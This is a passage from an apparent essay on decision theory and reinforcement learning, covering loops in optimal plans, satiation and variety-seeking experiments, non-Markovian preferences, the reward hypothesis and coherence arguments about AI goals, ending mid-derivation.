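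A finer description can reveal change that a coarser one hides, but not the reverse. If the map of stands is the same every year, so is the list of areas. If the map repeats every twelve years, the list repeats at least that often. But we can infer little about the map from a constant list. Suppose a forest has three kinds of tree, which ripen after 7, 11 and 13 years. It has 7 stands of the first kind, 11 of the second and 13 of the third, all equal in size, with one stand of each age for each kind. The owner fells one stand of each kind every year and always gets the same timber. The list of areas stays the same from year to year, but the map takes 1,001 years to repeat.

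The loop theorem holds under both descriptions, but the length of the loop depends partly on what we record. Even the deforested land is a fixed point only if we record just the trees, because the crops there are sown and harvested every year.

The length of a time step is also part of the description, and it can affect the best plan. Tahvonen reports that the largest possible cycle depends on the period length chosen for the model. To even out the harvest, an owner has to delay some felling by one period, which may be ten years in one model and a week in another. When trees grow smoothly, a week's delay near the best felling age loses almost nothing, because the extra growth roughly makes up for the wait. We would therefore expect shorter periods to produce smaller cycles, so some of the swing in a model with long periods may come from the choice of period length.

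### Repetition at different levels

This dependence on description bears on Yudkowsky's remark that repetition is not boring at very low or very high levels. He imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game new until it can watch its own code perform the same operations each time. The games and the code are descriptions of the same activity, but only the code looks repetitive.

In the even-flow forest, the constant timber supply is a high-level fact, and the growth of each tree is a low-level process. By Yudkowsky's standard, neither would make the forest's future dull, but the lack of anything new between those levels would. The thousandth felling is like the tenth, so a forester would learn nothing from it. Moving the activity from north to south and back adds the kind of change he dismissed in the recoloured video game.

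A town can also stay constant as a whole, with the same number of people of every age for centuries, while the people themselves lead very different lives. A demographer who recorded only ages would call the town a fixed point, but no theorem about the age table could show that its people lead repetitive lives. However, a maximizer whose reward depended only on the age table would get the same reward if every generation lived the same lives as the one before. If identical lives took even slightly fewer resources to provide, and the reward also counted the resources saved, the maximizer would choose identical lives.

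## A diner who tires of repeated meals: putting memory into the state

A reward based on an age table doesn't depend on repetition, but other rewards can. Suppose a diner eats one meal at each step, choosing from A (worth 10), B (worth 8) and C (worth 7). A meal is worth 4 less if the diner also ate it at the previous step.

Eating A every time now averages 6, because every serving after the first loses 4. Alternating A and B averages 9. No plan does better, since two meals in a row are worth at most 18 if they differ and at most 16 if they are the same.

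The value of a meal now depends on the meal before it, but the loop theorem still applies, unchanged, if the state records both the previous meal and the present one. "A after B" and "A after A" are then different states, with rewards of 10 and 6. There are nine such states, each with a fixed reward. The best policy is stationary and chooses B after A and A after B. The diner needs no memory beyond the state, which already contains the last meal, whereas the person pacing the cottage had to remember which room they had just left.

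Only the last of the four premises fails. The diner can reach the state "A after B" but can't stay in it, because a second helping of A changes the state to "A after A". The agent in the small world could also reach C but not stay there, and it too ended up in a loop of length two.

With a penalty of 4 for repeating a meal, even a very impatient diner alternates, because B at 8 beats a second A at 6. If the penalty is only 1.5, a second A is worth 8.5, more than B's 8. But eating B restores the next A to its full 10, so alternating still has the higher average, 9 against 8.5. A diner with a discount factor above 1/3 alternates, and a less patient one keeps eating A. If the penalty is less than 1, eating A every time is best at every discount factor.

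### Longer memories and longer loops

Now suppose the penalty applies if the diner ate the same meal at either of the previous two steps. Alternating between A and B then loses 4 on every meal, so the average falls to 5, worse than eating only A. Rotating through A, B and C averages 8.33. This is the best possible average, because three meals in a row are worth at most 25 if they all differ and at most 24 if two are the same.

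| Repeated plan | No penalty | Penalty covers one step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 4.33 |
| A, A, B, B, C | 8.6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the penalty covers three steps, the diner can't avoid it with only three meals. The plan A, A, B, B, C takes the penalty on two meals out of five and beats the simple rotation, which takes it on every meal. A fourth meal worth 6 would let the diner avoid the penalty by rotating through all four, for an average of 7.75.

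Longer memories lengthen the loop but don't remove it. With *k* meals and a memory of *m* steps, the diner's choice depends on one of *k*ᵐ recent histories, a finite number, so the counting step still leads to a loop. For thirty dishes and a memory of 29 dinners, there are about 7 × 10⁴² histories, so the theorem allows an extremely long loop. But if the diner likes all thirty dishes equally, serving them in a fixed order and repeating that thirty-day menu forever avoids every penalty.

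All this requires a memory of fixed length, which preferences over complete histories need not have.

### Satiation and habit

Real satiation fades gradually. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, describe it with a satiation level *y*, which rises with each helping and then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. The pleasure of eating an amount *x* is

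$$v(y+x) - v(y),$$

where *v* is a concave function, so the same helping adds less when *y* is already high. The next satiation level is ρ(*y* + *x*), where ρ is the share that survives one step.

If *v* is the square root and ρ is 0.2, the first helping gives a pleasure of 1. A second helping straight afterwards gives √1.2 − √0.2, or about 0.65. If the diner skips a step first, it gives about 0.82. Baucells and Sarin point out in an earlier paper, *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, that when the gap is long enough for satiation to vanish, pleasure depends only on the present meal and the model matches the ordinary one.

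They chose this form partly because two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart should give about as much pleasure as two eaten at once. In a model without memory, a concave reward makes the separated slices better, since each one counts as a first slice. A maximizer could then get more reward by cutting its cake into crumbs and eating one per step. With this form, satiation from one crumb carries over to the next, so splitting the cake stops helping as the steps get shorter.

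Habit works in the opposite direction to satiation. Baucells and Sarin add a reference level *r*, the amount the diner is used to, which moves a fraction α of the way towards actual consumption *x* at each step. Pleasure becomes *v*(*y* + *x* − *r*) − *v*(*y*), and satiation *y* builds up only from consumption above the reference level. Going without a habitual good therefore hurts, and in their numerical examples a shortfall below zero counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

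In one example, a consumer chooses between two goods ten times. Good A has twice the weight of good B but, unlike B, causes satiation and habit, with ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.05. If the consumer picks whichever good gives more pleasure at each step, they choose A all ten times, for a total of 3.91, which ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible plans. The best plan is A, B, A, B, A, B and then A four times, which totals 4.16. At the second step B gives 0.29, compared with 0.42 for A, but choosing B raises the pleasure from the next helping of A from 0.39 to 0.54.

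With three equally good options, the strength of habit determines how many the consumer uses. When α is 0.01 or less, the best plan rotates through all three. At 0.05, it alternates between two and never uses the third. At 0.1 or more, it sticks to one, because starting on another would create a habit that the consumer then has to keep satisfying. Baucells and Sarin suggest that people with identical tastes could therefore end up with different hobbies or favourite cuisines, depending on an arbitrary first choice.

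The result in the example with A and B depends heavily on the limit of ten occasions. If the consumer eats only A, the reference level climbs towards one full helping and the pleasure of each helping shrinks towards zero. B gives a third of a unit every time. Over ten meals, eating only B totals 3.33, less than the 3.91 from eating only A, but from the 21st meal onwards B's total is higher. Alternating forever ends up averaging only about 0.02 per meal, because a diner who is used to A suffers at every meal without it. With an endless future and enough patience, eating only B is far better than either plan. Here a value that depends on the past favours a fixed point, and the diner avoids the more exciting meal because it would make later ones less enjoyable.

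Satiation and habit can take any value within a range, so the model has infinitely many states, like the saving economy, and the counting step fails. But the effects of old meals soon fade. With ρ = 0.2, about a ten-millionth of a helping's satiation is left after ten steps. Habit lasts longer, but with α = 0.05 a meal's effect on the reference level halves every 13 or 14 steps. A model that dropped everything older than a few hundred meals and rounded the satiation and habit levels would have finitely many states and behave almost the same way.

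According to *Everything in Moderation*, which studies models of this type, researchers did not know how to determine a real person's starting level of satiation or the rate at which it decays.

### Do people want the variety they choose?

People are not very good at judging their own satiation either. In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson asked people to choose three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each snack on the day.

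In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students and six kinds of snack, at weekly intervals. Students who chose in advance picked an average of 2.27 different kinds, compared with 1.61 for those who chose week by week.

The difference persisted in tests of three reasons that might have justified it. Letting students taste every snack first, in case they were spreading their risk because they were unsure what they liked, left the figure at 2.29. Promising them samples of everything straight after the choice, in case they wanted to learn about unfamiliar snacks, lowered it only to 2.14, which was not a significant change. Reminding students who chose weekly what they had eaten, in case they wanted variety but had forgotten, raised their figure only from 1.61 to 1.66.

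On the later dates, Read and Loewenstein also asked the advance choosers whether they would prefer a different snack. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted to change at least once, and 31 of those changes were towards less variety. The students knew they would get the original snack anyway, so they had little reason to pretend to regret their choice.

One explanation is that people planning ahead treat a week as if it were much shorter. Someone who expects to be tired of a favourite snack at the second session but to want it again by the third would choose it first and last, with something else between. Among students who picked two of one kind and one of another, 65 per cent of those choosing in advance used this order, compared with 28 per cent of those choosing week by week. In another experiment, 122 graduate students made hypothetical choices for three successive days and three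 successive weeks. Those who considered days first picked an average of 2.32 kinds for the days and 1.90 for the weeks. Those who considered weeks first picked about as many kinds for the weeks as for the days. The length of the gap apparently affected their choices only when the question drew attention to it.

In the opening meal example, such a mistake lowers the diner's reward by 1 per meal. If satiation has gone by the next meal, eating A every time is worth 10 a meal, but a diner who wrongly expects the penalty of 4 will alternate A and B and average 9.

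On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children a choice of two similar chocolate bars at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each kind. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, 12 ended up with both kinds, about what random choice would produce. Misjudged time can't explain the difference, because the bars went into the same bag within a minute of each other and the children had no more reason to expect boredom in one case than in the other. Seeing two choices together seems to be enough to make people diversify. The sample was small, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. *The Offer Framing Effect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2024 study that also found a stronger preference for variety when items came in bundles, although the catalogue counts it as a failed replication of an earlier paper.

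People sometimes choose variety at the expense of their enjoyment even when they aren't planning ahead. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched from a favourite to things they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating the favourite. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, describe one of the experiments. Each of 59 people made 20 choices of a song to hear, ten from a set of three songs and ten from a set of six. The three extra songs in the larger set were ones the listener had rated poorly, and the experimenters expected nobody to pick them. But people chose the best available song 50 per cent of the time from the set of three and only 35 per cent of the time from the set of six.

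Ratner and colleagues found no evidence that hearing a poor song made the next good one sound better. They did find that people preferred the varied sequences in retrospect, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time. In their reanalysis, Brown and Feinberg estimate that people rated the same song about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale when they had chosen it from six songs instead of three. If so, having alternatives adds some pleasure, but it doesn't show in the average ratings because people also chose poorer songs.

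Satiation can pass quickly. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) had 106 people listen either to their favourite song nine times or to a nine-song mixture of their top three. People enjoyed the mixture more when the songs played without a break, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a one-minute pause between songs. In a second experiment, 70 students compiled playlists of classical music. They chose more variety in advance than when choosing piece by piece, but only when there were two-minute gaps between pieces. For uninterrupted listening, their predictions of how much variety they would want were about right.

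The snack results mostly suggest misprediction, since the people who had planned for variety later wanted less of it. *Which Is Better* (2001) supports this reading with audio tracks. Participants liked the low-variety sets most, but were more likely to pick high-variety ones when choosing everything together. Misprediction doesn't explain all the variety, though, because more than half of the students who chose week by week, without having to predict anything, still had at least two kinds of snack over three weeks.

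The preference for varied sequences in retrospect is harder to interpret. If only the enjoyment of each moment counts, the preference is an error of memory. If people care about what a stretch of life contains as a whole, it may be evidence of what they value, and variety can be worth hearing a poor song. The experiments can't show which view is right. They also provide little evidence about very long futures, because someone who would happily eat the same chocolate bar on three successive Tuesdays might not be happy to eat it on a million.

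### Rewarding the spread of visits

A designer can also encourage variety without modelling boredom, by rewarding an agent for how evenly it spreads its time over the possible states. Elad Hazan, Sham Kakade and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an agent with no task yet should explore in this way. If *d*(*s*) is the share of time the agent spends in state *s*, its score is the *entropy* of those shares:

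$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\ln d(s)$$

The entropy is zero if the agent stays in one state and highest if it spends equal time in all of them.

An average of state rewards is a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each state, so alternating between two holdable states cannot beat staying in the better one. Entropy is a concave function of those shares, so a mixture can score higher than any of its components. For example, staying in either of two rooms scores 0, while splitting the time equally between them scores ln 2, about 0.69. Problems of this kind are called *convex reinforcement learning* because maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex.

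In the cottage, a stationary policy that makes one definite choice in each room scores at most 0.69, which the person gets by walking back and forth between two adjoining rooms. To reach the maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10, they have to spend a third of the time in each room. They could do this by spending two minutes in the kitchen, one in the hall, two by the fire and one in the hall, then repeating the loop. This plan requires memory, because they have to know which way they were going when they are in the hall, and whether they have already spent a minute there when they are in either end room.

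The person can also decide by tossing a coin. If they stay in or leave an end room with equal probability, and turn left or right from the hall with equal probability, the long-run shares are again a third each. These probabilities match the frequencies in the six-minute plan, where the person leaves the kitchen after half of the minutes spent there and turns each way from the hall equally often. A randomized stationary policy can match the long-run shares of any loop in the same way, without memory.

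Tossing coins is a poor substitute for memory when the run is short. Suppose the person starts in the kitchen and someone scores the share of time spent in each room after six minutes. The plan with memory always gives the ideal two minutes in each room, while the coin-tossing policy does so with probability one in eight. An agent that has to visit states evenly in a single short run must keep track of where it has been.

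Hazan and colleagues' method finds such a policy by solving a series of ordinary reward-maximization problems. In each round it gives every state a reward of −ln *d*(*s*), so the states visited least get the highest rewards. If the person has spent 70 per cent of the time in the kitchen, 20 per cent in the hall and 10 per cent by the fire, the rewards are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. An ordinary maximizer of these rewards would go to the fire and stay there. The method mixes a little of that policy into the existing one, recalculates the shares and repeats.

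Entropy can also be a bonus added to ordinary rewards. Suppose the diner has no memory of past meals and maximizes the average worth of a meal plus τ times the entropy of the menu. The best share for each meal is then proportional to *e*^(worth/τ). With τ = 2, the diner eats A 63 per cent of the time, B 23 per cent and C 14 per cent. The penalty that keeps a language model's answers varied leads to the same formula.

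An agent that maximizes entropy will not settle in one best state, but once it has visited every state, it gains nothing from doing anything new. The six-minute round of the cottage is optimal, even if the agent repeats it a billion times. In a large world, most states might differ only in details that no person would care about, such as the position of a grain of dust, and entropy weights them all equally.

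### Diminishing returns that never recover

Satiation wears off, but some things lose value permanently with each repetition. A second photograph of a room adds less to an album than the first, however long the photographer waits. Mathematicians call a score *submodular* if an item never adds more to a collection after the collection has grown. Manish Prajapat and colleagues brought such scores into reinforcement learning in 2023.

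If only the first visit to each place earns reward, the state has to include the set of places already visited. A hundred places have about 10³⁰ possible sets, which again is too many to list. The set can only grow, and once it includes every place, the agent can earn no more reward, so all actions are equally good, including doing nothing.

A meal could also lose its worth more slowly and never recover it. The second serving would be worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best plan at any discount factor is to pick whichever meal is currently worth most, because this takes the largest rewards first. The plan begins A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, A, C.

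The diner now has to remember how many times they have eaten each meal. Those counts grow without limit, so the world has infinitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. But if the diner always settles ties the same way, the order of the meals still repeats every 25 meals, with ten servings of A, eight of B and seven of C. After a thousand meals, the next serving of A is worth about 0.025.

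## A walk along a cliff: preferences over whole histories

We fitted the diner's boredom into the standard model by including a few past meals in the state, but we still gave each meal a number and added them up. People often judge a stretch of time as a whole, as the listeners did when they looked back more fondly on varied music than on the songs they had enjoyed most. It isn't obvious that a rational agent's view of a future must split into rewards for its separate moments.

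In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) tests this idea on an endless walk. Three parallel paths run along the side of a cliff. A walker can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis gives a value of 100 to walking the low path forever, 50 to the high path and 0 to the middle one, and also assigns values to walks that change paths.

| Walk | Value Pitis assigns | Value with γ = 0.9 |
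|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump at the first chance | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, jump one step later | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, jump at the first two chances | 70 | 70 |
| High path, the same jumps one step later | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

The assigned values don't look irrational, but no fixed discount factor reproduces them. This holds even if the walker gets one reward for staying on a path and another for leaving it, which is more flexible than one reward per state.

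If a walker on the middle path keeps putting off the jump, the first delay lowers the value by 10, from 80 to 70. With a fixed discount factor γ, the second delay lowers it by 10γ, the third by 10γ², and so on, so never jumping lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) in total. On the high path, the first delay also lowers the value by 10, from 70 to 60, so never jumping lowers it by the same total. The high path starts 10 points behind the middle path, at 70 against 80, so it must also end 10 points behind, whatever γ is, but Pitis wanted it to end 50 points ahead.

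The assigned values do fit if the discount factor can differ between paths. Never jumping has to carry a penalty of 80 on the middle path and 20 on the high path, which requires a discount factor per step of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path.

### What the cliff leaves standing

Pitis proved that a rational agent's values always have this more flexible form, given seven axioms. Four of them are standard conditions for choosing between gambles. Another makes the agent indifferent between plans that lead to exactly the same course of events. *Dynamic consistency* requires the agent's ranking of later plans to be the same before and after it takes the present step. *Horizon continuity* requires that if the agent follows a plan for longer and longer before switching to another, the value approaches that of never switching. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following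 a plan is

$$U(s, a, \text{plan}) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \text{plan})\big],$$

where *s*′ is the next state, 𝔼 stands for the expected value, and Γ is a discount factor that can vary with the state and the action.

Γ can even exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Suppose the high path is slippery, and half the time a walker who tries to stay on it slides down to the middle. If Γ is 1.2 there and the reward is 25, the value *U* of always trying to stay satisfies *U* = 25 + 1.2(0.5*U* + 0.5 × 80), so *U* = 182.5.

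The original cliff example violates the premise that value is a sum of state rewards with one discount factor, but the best walk is still monotonous. From any path, the walker does best to jump down as soon as possible and follow the low path forever.

Pitis gives a general proof, without mentioning rewards, that a stationary policy is enough. Suppose some plan is best from every state. After one step, restarting the plan is at least as good as continuing it, because the plan is best from whatever state the agent has reached. The agent can therefore use the plan's first rule twice before moving on to the second, then three times, and so on. By horizon continuity, using the first rule forever is also best. In a finite deterministic world, the agent then ends up in a loop, by the same counting step as before.

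An average reward violates horizon continuity, because no finite stretch of a future affects it. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents that maximize an average, although the argument that cuts up loops gave the same result for them.

Pitis also shows that for any discount factor below 1, there are rewards that give an ordinary maximizer the same best plan with the same value. A fixed discount factor can still misrank the inferior plans, which matters if the agent can't find or carry out the best one. If a landslide closed the low path, a walker on the high path who used the values for γ = 0.9 would jump to the middle path and stay there, because −20 is higher than −30. By the values Pitis assigned, staying on the high path would be better.

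### Work, play and different kinds of patience

Each walker on the cliff has a single set of preferences, but a person with several aims may be more patient about some of them than about others. A second paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), considers someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3, but the daily discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The value of a plan is the sum of the discounted totals for work and play.

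| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

Playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. As seen from today, playing tomorrow as well would gain 0.25 and lose 0.27, so the best plan is to play once and then get to work. But tomorrow, playing that day will again gain 0.5 and lose 0.3, so a person who reconsiders every morning plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

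Carrying out the best plan takes memory, because the person has to know that they have already played. This example has only one state, so the only deterministic stationary policies are "always work" and "always play". For any fixed pair of rewards and any single discount factor, one of those two is at least as good as every other plan, so no such rewards can make it strictly best to play once and then work.

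Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose each aim and the combined preference satisfy the standard axioms and dynamic consistency, and the combined preference is indifferent between two futures whenever every aim is. If the aims can have any discount factors, no combined preference can meet these conditions while ignoring the past, because its discount factor would have to equal that of each aim, which is possible only if the aims all have the same one.

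The solution is to give each aim a weight and multiply it at every step by that aim's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person goes to work as planned. The state needs only one extra number for each aim, which is much less than a record of every past day.

The weight of play relative to work shrinks by a factor of 5/9 every day, so the enlarged state never recurs and the counting step fails. Even so, the person only works from the second day on.

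This solution also applies the first day's preferences forever, which Pitis considers a drawback if tastes change. He suggests letting old weights fade. In his example, the person's tastes gradually change until they enjoy play only after at least nine days without it. At every rate of fading he tried, the best plan eventually settled into play every tenth day, a loop of length ten.

### Tasks that no reward can express

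A designer may also find that no reward attached to states or moves produces the behavior they want. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one version, a task is a list of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every policy on the list is optimal and every other policy is worse.

One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position. If the reward depends only on the position and the move, it is the same whether that move continues a straight line or turns a corner, so no such reward function expresses this task.

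Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, no matter which action goes with which state. Suppose some rewards made both acceptable policies best. Then both actions would achieve the maximum in the Bellman equation in each state, so taking the same action in both states would be just as good. The maximum is taken over actions in each state separately, but the task depends on whether the actions in the two states differ.

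Abel and colleagues also sampled random lists of policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the lists, and the share fell as the policies on a list became less alike. An efficient method finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

Adding the agent's last direction to the state solves the problem on the grid, because the designer can then give a point for each move in the same direction. But if the grid has walls, and bumping into one leaves the agent in place, it ends up pushing against a wall forever.

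### When value adds up

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a preference must meet for rewards to express it. The hypothesis is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that maximizing the expected sum of a reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

The argument starts from preferences between gambles over finite histories and four axioms that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, though it may find them equally good. Its preferences must not be circular. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two it prefers. And if it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

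An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function *u* over histories. We can always turn this utility into a sum of rewards by defining the reward for each step as the change in *u* that it causes. But that change can depend on everything that happened before, so these rewards are not state rewards in the ordinary sense.

A fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. Take any two futures *A* and *B*, and put the same first step *t* in front of both. The axiom requires

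$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that first step. Bowling and colleagues express the condition through gambles and call it *temporal γ-indifference*. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form *u*(*th*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) for every step *t* and later history *h*, where *r* is a reward that depends only on the step.

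The diner who loses 4 points by repeating the previous meal breaks the fifth axiom. As a first meal, A beats B 10 to 8. After a serving of A, B beats A 8 to 6. Adding the same first step to both options reverses the preference, so γ would have to be negative. The first four axioms are common, though disputed, conditions for rational choice. It is harder to see why rationality would require the fifth, since the diner isn't making a mistake.

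Ordinary state rewards also can't represent some preferences about risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. Its best choice depends on the earlier reward, even if that reward affects nothing else in the world. Ordinary rewards can represent this preference if the state includes the earlier reward.

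Later work covers more kinds of goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for expressing goals that have several objectives, that involve attitudes to risk, or that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic goals, in which a second objective matters only when the first is tied. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a variable discount factor from axioms about preferences, as Pitis did.

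Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare many ways of specifying a goal and consider it an open question which axioms for goals are right. They classify average reward as more expressive than the usual discounted reward. The loop theorem covers both, so a more expressive kind of goal does not necessarily lead to a more varied future.

Discounted sums of rewards remain a standard assumption. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses one to represent a designer's preferences between endless sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) lets a person value a whole course of events without splitting that value into rewards, but each course ends after a fixed number of steps.

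### Utility over states is an extra assumption

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between outcomes, but they don't specify what an outcome is. It could be the state of the world at one moment or the world's entire history.

Some writers on AI risk have used theorems of this kind to argue that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. These *coherence arguments* start from the idea that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will waste resources. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this says little about behaviour if utility can depend on histories. Grace (2021) illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximizes expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any behaviour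 is consistent with coherence, because an agent could rank the history it produced above all others.

The usual example of wasted resources is a *money pump*. Someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and pays a little for each swap, so they end up back where they started, with less money. If outcomes are whole histories, though, the swaps are part of the outcome, and the person may have enjoyed them. AI Impacts compares this to buying airline tickets. A traveller who pays to fly to several cities and then home again doesn't feel cheated on arrival.

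The expected-utility theorem alone therefore doesn't imply that a rational agent would settle into a loop. We also have to assume that the agent values states, and that the value of a future depends on those states in the right way.

One reply is that advanced AI will probably care about states of the world anyway. Developers grade systems by their results, and a system that wasted energy running in circles would score poorly, so training should remove strange preferences over histories. This is plausible, although trained agents may not want what their training rewarded. But it is a prediction about how people will build AI, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

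The reply is also not enough to support the loop argument. A client who orders a bridge cares about the result, not how the builders move their arms. But the client may also care whether anyone died during construction, which is a fact about the past. Two identical bridges can therefore differ in value to someone who cares only about results.

We could try to include the deaths in the present state, since they leave graves and grieving families behind. A detailed enough description of the world contains many traces of its history, so a reward based on it can depend on much of the past. Assuming that an agent cares about world states restricts its behaviour only if those states leave a lot out.

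### Putting the whole history into the state

We can go further and make the entire history part of the state. Any value that depends on the past then becomes the value of a state. Every plan, even one that chooses states by the digits of π, becomes a stationary policy, because the current state contains everything the plan could refer to. A stationary policy is still always enough, but this no longer rules out any plan.

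The counting step also fails when each state is a whole history. A history only grows, like the text of a language model's answer, so no state ever repeats. The cottage has three rooms, but someone who starts in the kitchen could have any of about 8 × 10²² histories after an hour. Even a person who sits by the fire for a week enters a new state every minute, because their history keeps getting longer.

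If we leave the past out of the state, the rooms recur and the loop theorem applies, but only to values that ignore whatever we left out. This is a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the theorem against every rational agent. The theorem covers every preference when states are complete histories, but then it rules out nothing. Simpler states give a definite prediction about fewer agents.

A middle course is to record only the parts of the past that affect the agent's preferences. In the 2019 paper, Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same physical state and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after both. For the diner who dislikes repeating the last meal, all histories that end with A count as the same state, however many meals came before.

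*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) constructs the smallest memory of this kind for problems that end on a fixed date. Its test for grouping two histories is stricter because it also compares whole lives. The histories must end in the same physical state, the person must be indifferent between them whenever the same future follows, and they must remain equivalent after any shared next step.

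Even if the physical world is finite, the number of these groups can be finite or infinite. If it is finite, we can treat the groups as states. Then, in a deterministic world, if an agent satisfies Pitis's axioms and has a best plan, at least one of its best plans ends in a loop. The argument works only when value ignores so much of the past that the infinitely many possible histories reduce to finitely many groups.

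The number of groups doesn't depend on how far back the agent's memory goes. Suppose someone in the cottage may have promised, in the first minute, to stay in the kitchen forever, and cares more about keeping promises than about warmth. Even a billion years later, they should stay in the kitchen if they made the promise and go to sit by the fire if they didn't. But only two pasts are relevant, one with the promise and one without, so with three rooms there are six states.

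With infinitely many groups, the theorem no longer applies, but the best future may still be repetitive, as it was for the person who played once and then worked forever. Another example is a monk who values a daily ritual more the longer it has continued without a break. The monk has to keep count of the days, and the count never returns to an earlier number. Yet the monk has even more reason to repeat the ritual than someone who values every performance equally.

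A composer who values a new piece only if it differs from all earlier ones also needs a growing record of them. The composer has no reason to repeat a piece as long as there is always a new one left to write.

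## Endless growth and finite memory: how many states there are

The loop theorem assumes that the number of states is finite. A composer, for example, can write new pieces forever only if there are infinitely many pieces to write. With infinitely many states, an agent can go on forever without repeating itself, but it may also have no best plan.

In 1983 the American philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving until someone opens it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him asking when we should drink it. Whichever day we choose, the wine would be better a day later. But if we always wait another day, we never drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

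Here the state is the bottle's age, which has no upper limit. Suppose drinking the wine after *n* days is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), with no discounting. The values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but no plan reaches 1. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) uses the same payoffs and shows that leaving the decision to chance doesn't help. Any plan that ever opens the bottle has a positive probability of opening it on some particular day, when the wine is worth less than 1.

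The problem can't be seen from the Bellman equation, which has a solution in which an unopened bottle is worth 1 at every age and the corresponding policy is to wait. In the small world, the policy derived from the solution did collect the full value given by the solution, because discounting shrank the value still to come to zero. With the wine, the value still to come is 1 every day, and the drinker never receives it.

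Discounting often restores a best day. If the wine is worth *n* after *n* days and γ is 0.9, its discounted worth peaks at about 3.49 on days 9 and 10. But a wine can improve fast enough to cancel the discount. Hordijk and Tijms (1971), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, gave an example in which stopping in state *n* earns

$$\frac{1 - 1/n}{\gamma^n}.$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 gets a discounted value of 1 by stopping in state 10 and 1.1 by stopping in state 100. It can get as close as it likes to a limit of about 1.11 without reaching it. The lack of a best policy here requires rewards that grow without limit. If rewards are bounded, future rewards are discounted, and each state offers finitely many actions, some stationary policy is optimal even with infinitely many states.

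### A fortune that keeps growing

A best plan can exist even when rewards are unbounded. Suppose an investor with capital *k* consumes *c* at each step and earns 10 per cent on the rest, so the next step's capital is 1.1(*k* − *c*). The reward is ln *c*, and the discount factor is 0.95.

The investor earns a 10 per cent return however rich they become. But for Ramsey's planner, and under the standard assumptions that Augeraud-Veron and colleagues list, the return on an extra unit of capital falls to zero as capital grows.

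To solve the investor's problem, try a value of the form *V*(*k*) = 20 ln *k* + *B*, where *B* is a constant. The Bellman equation then asks for the *c* that maximizes

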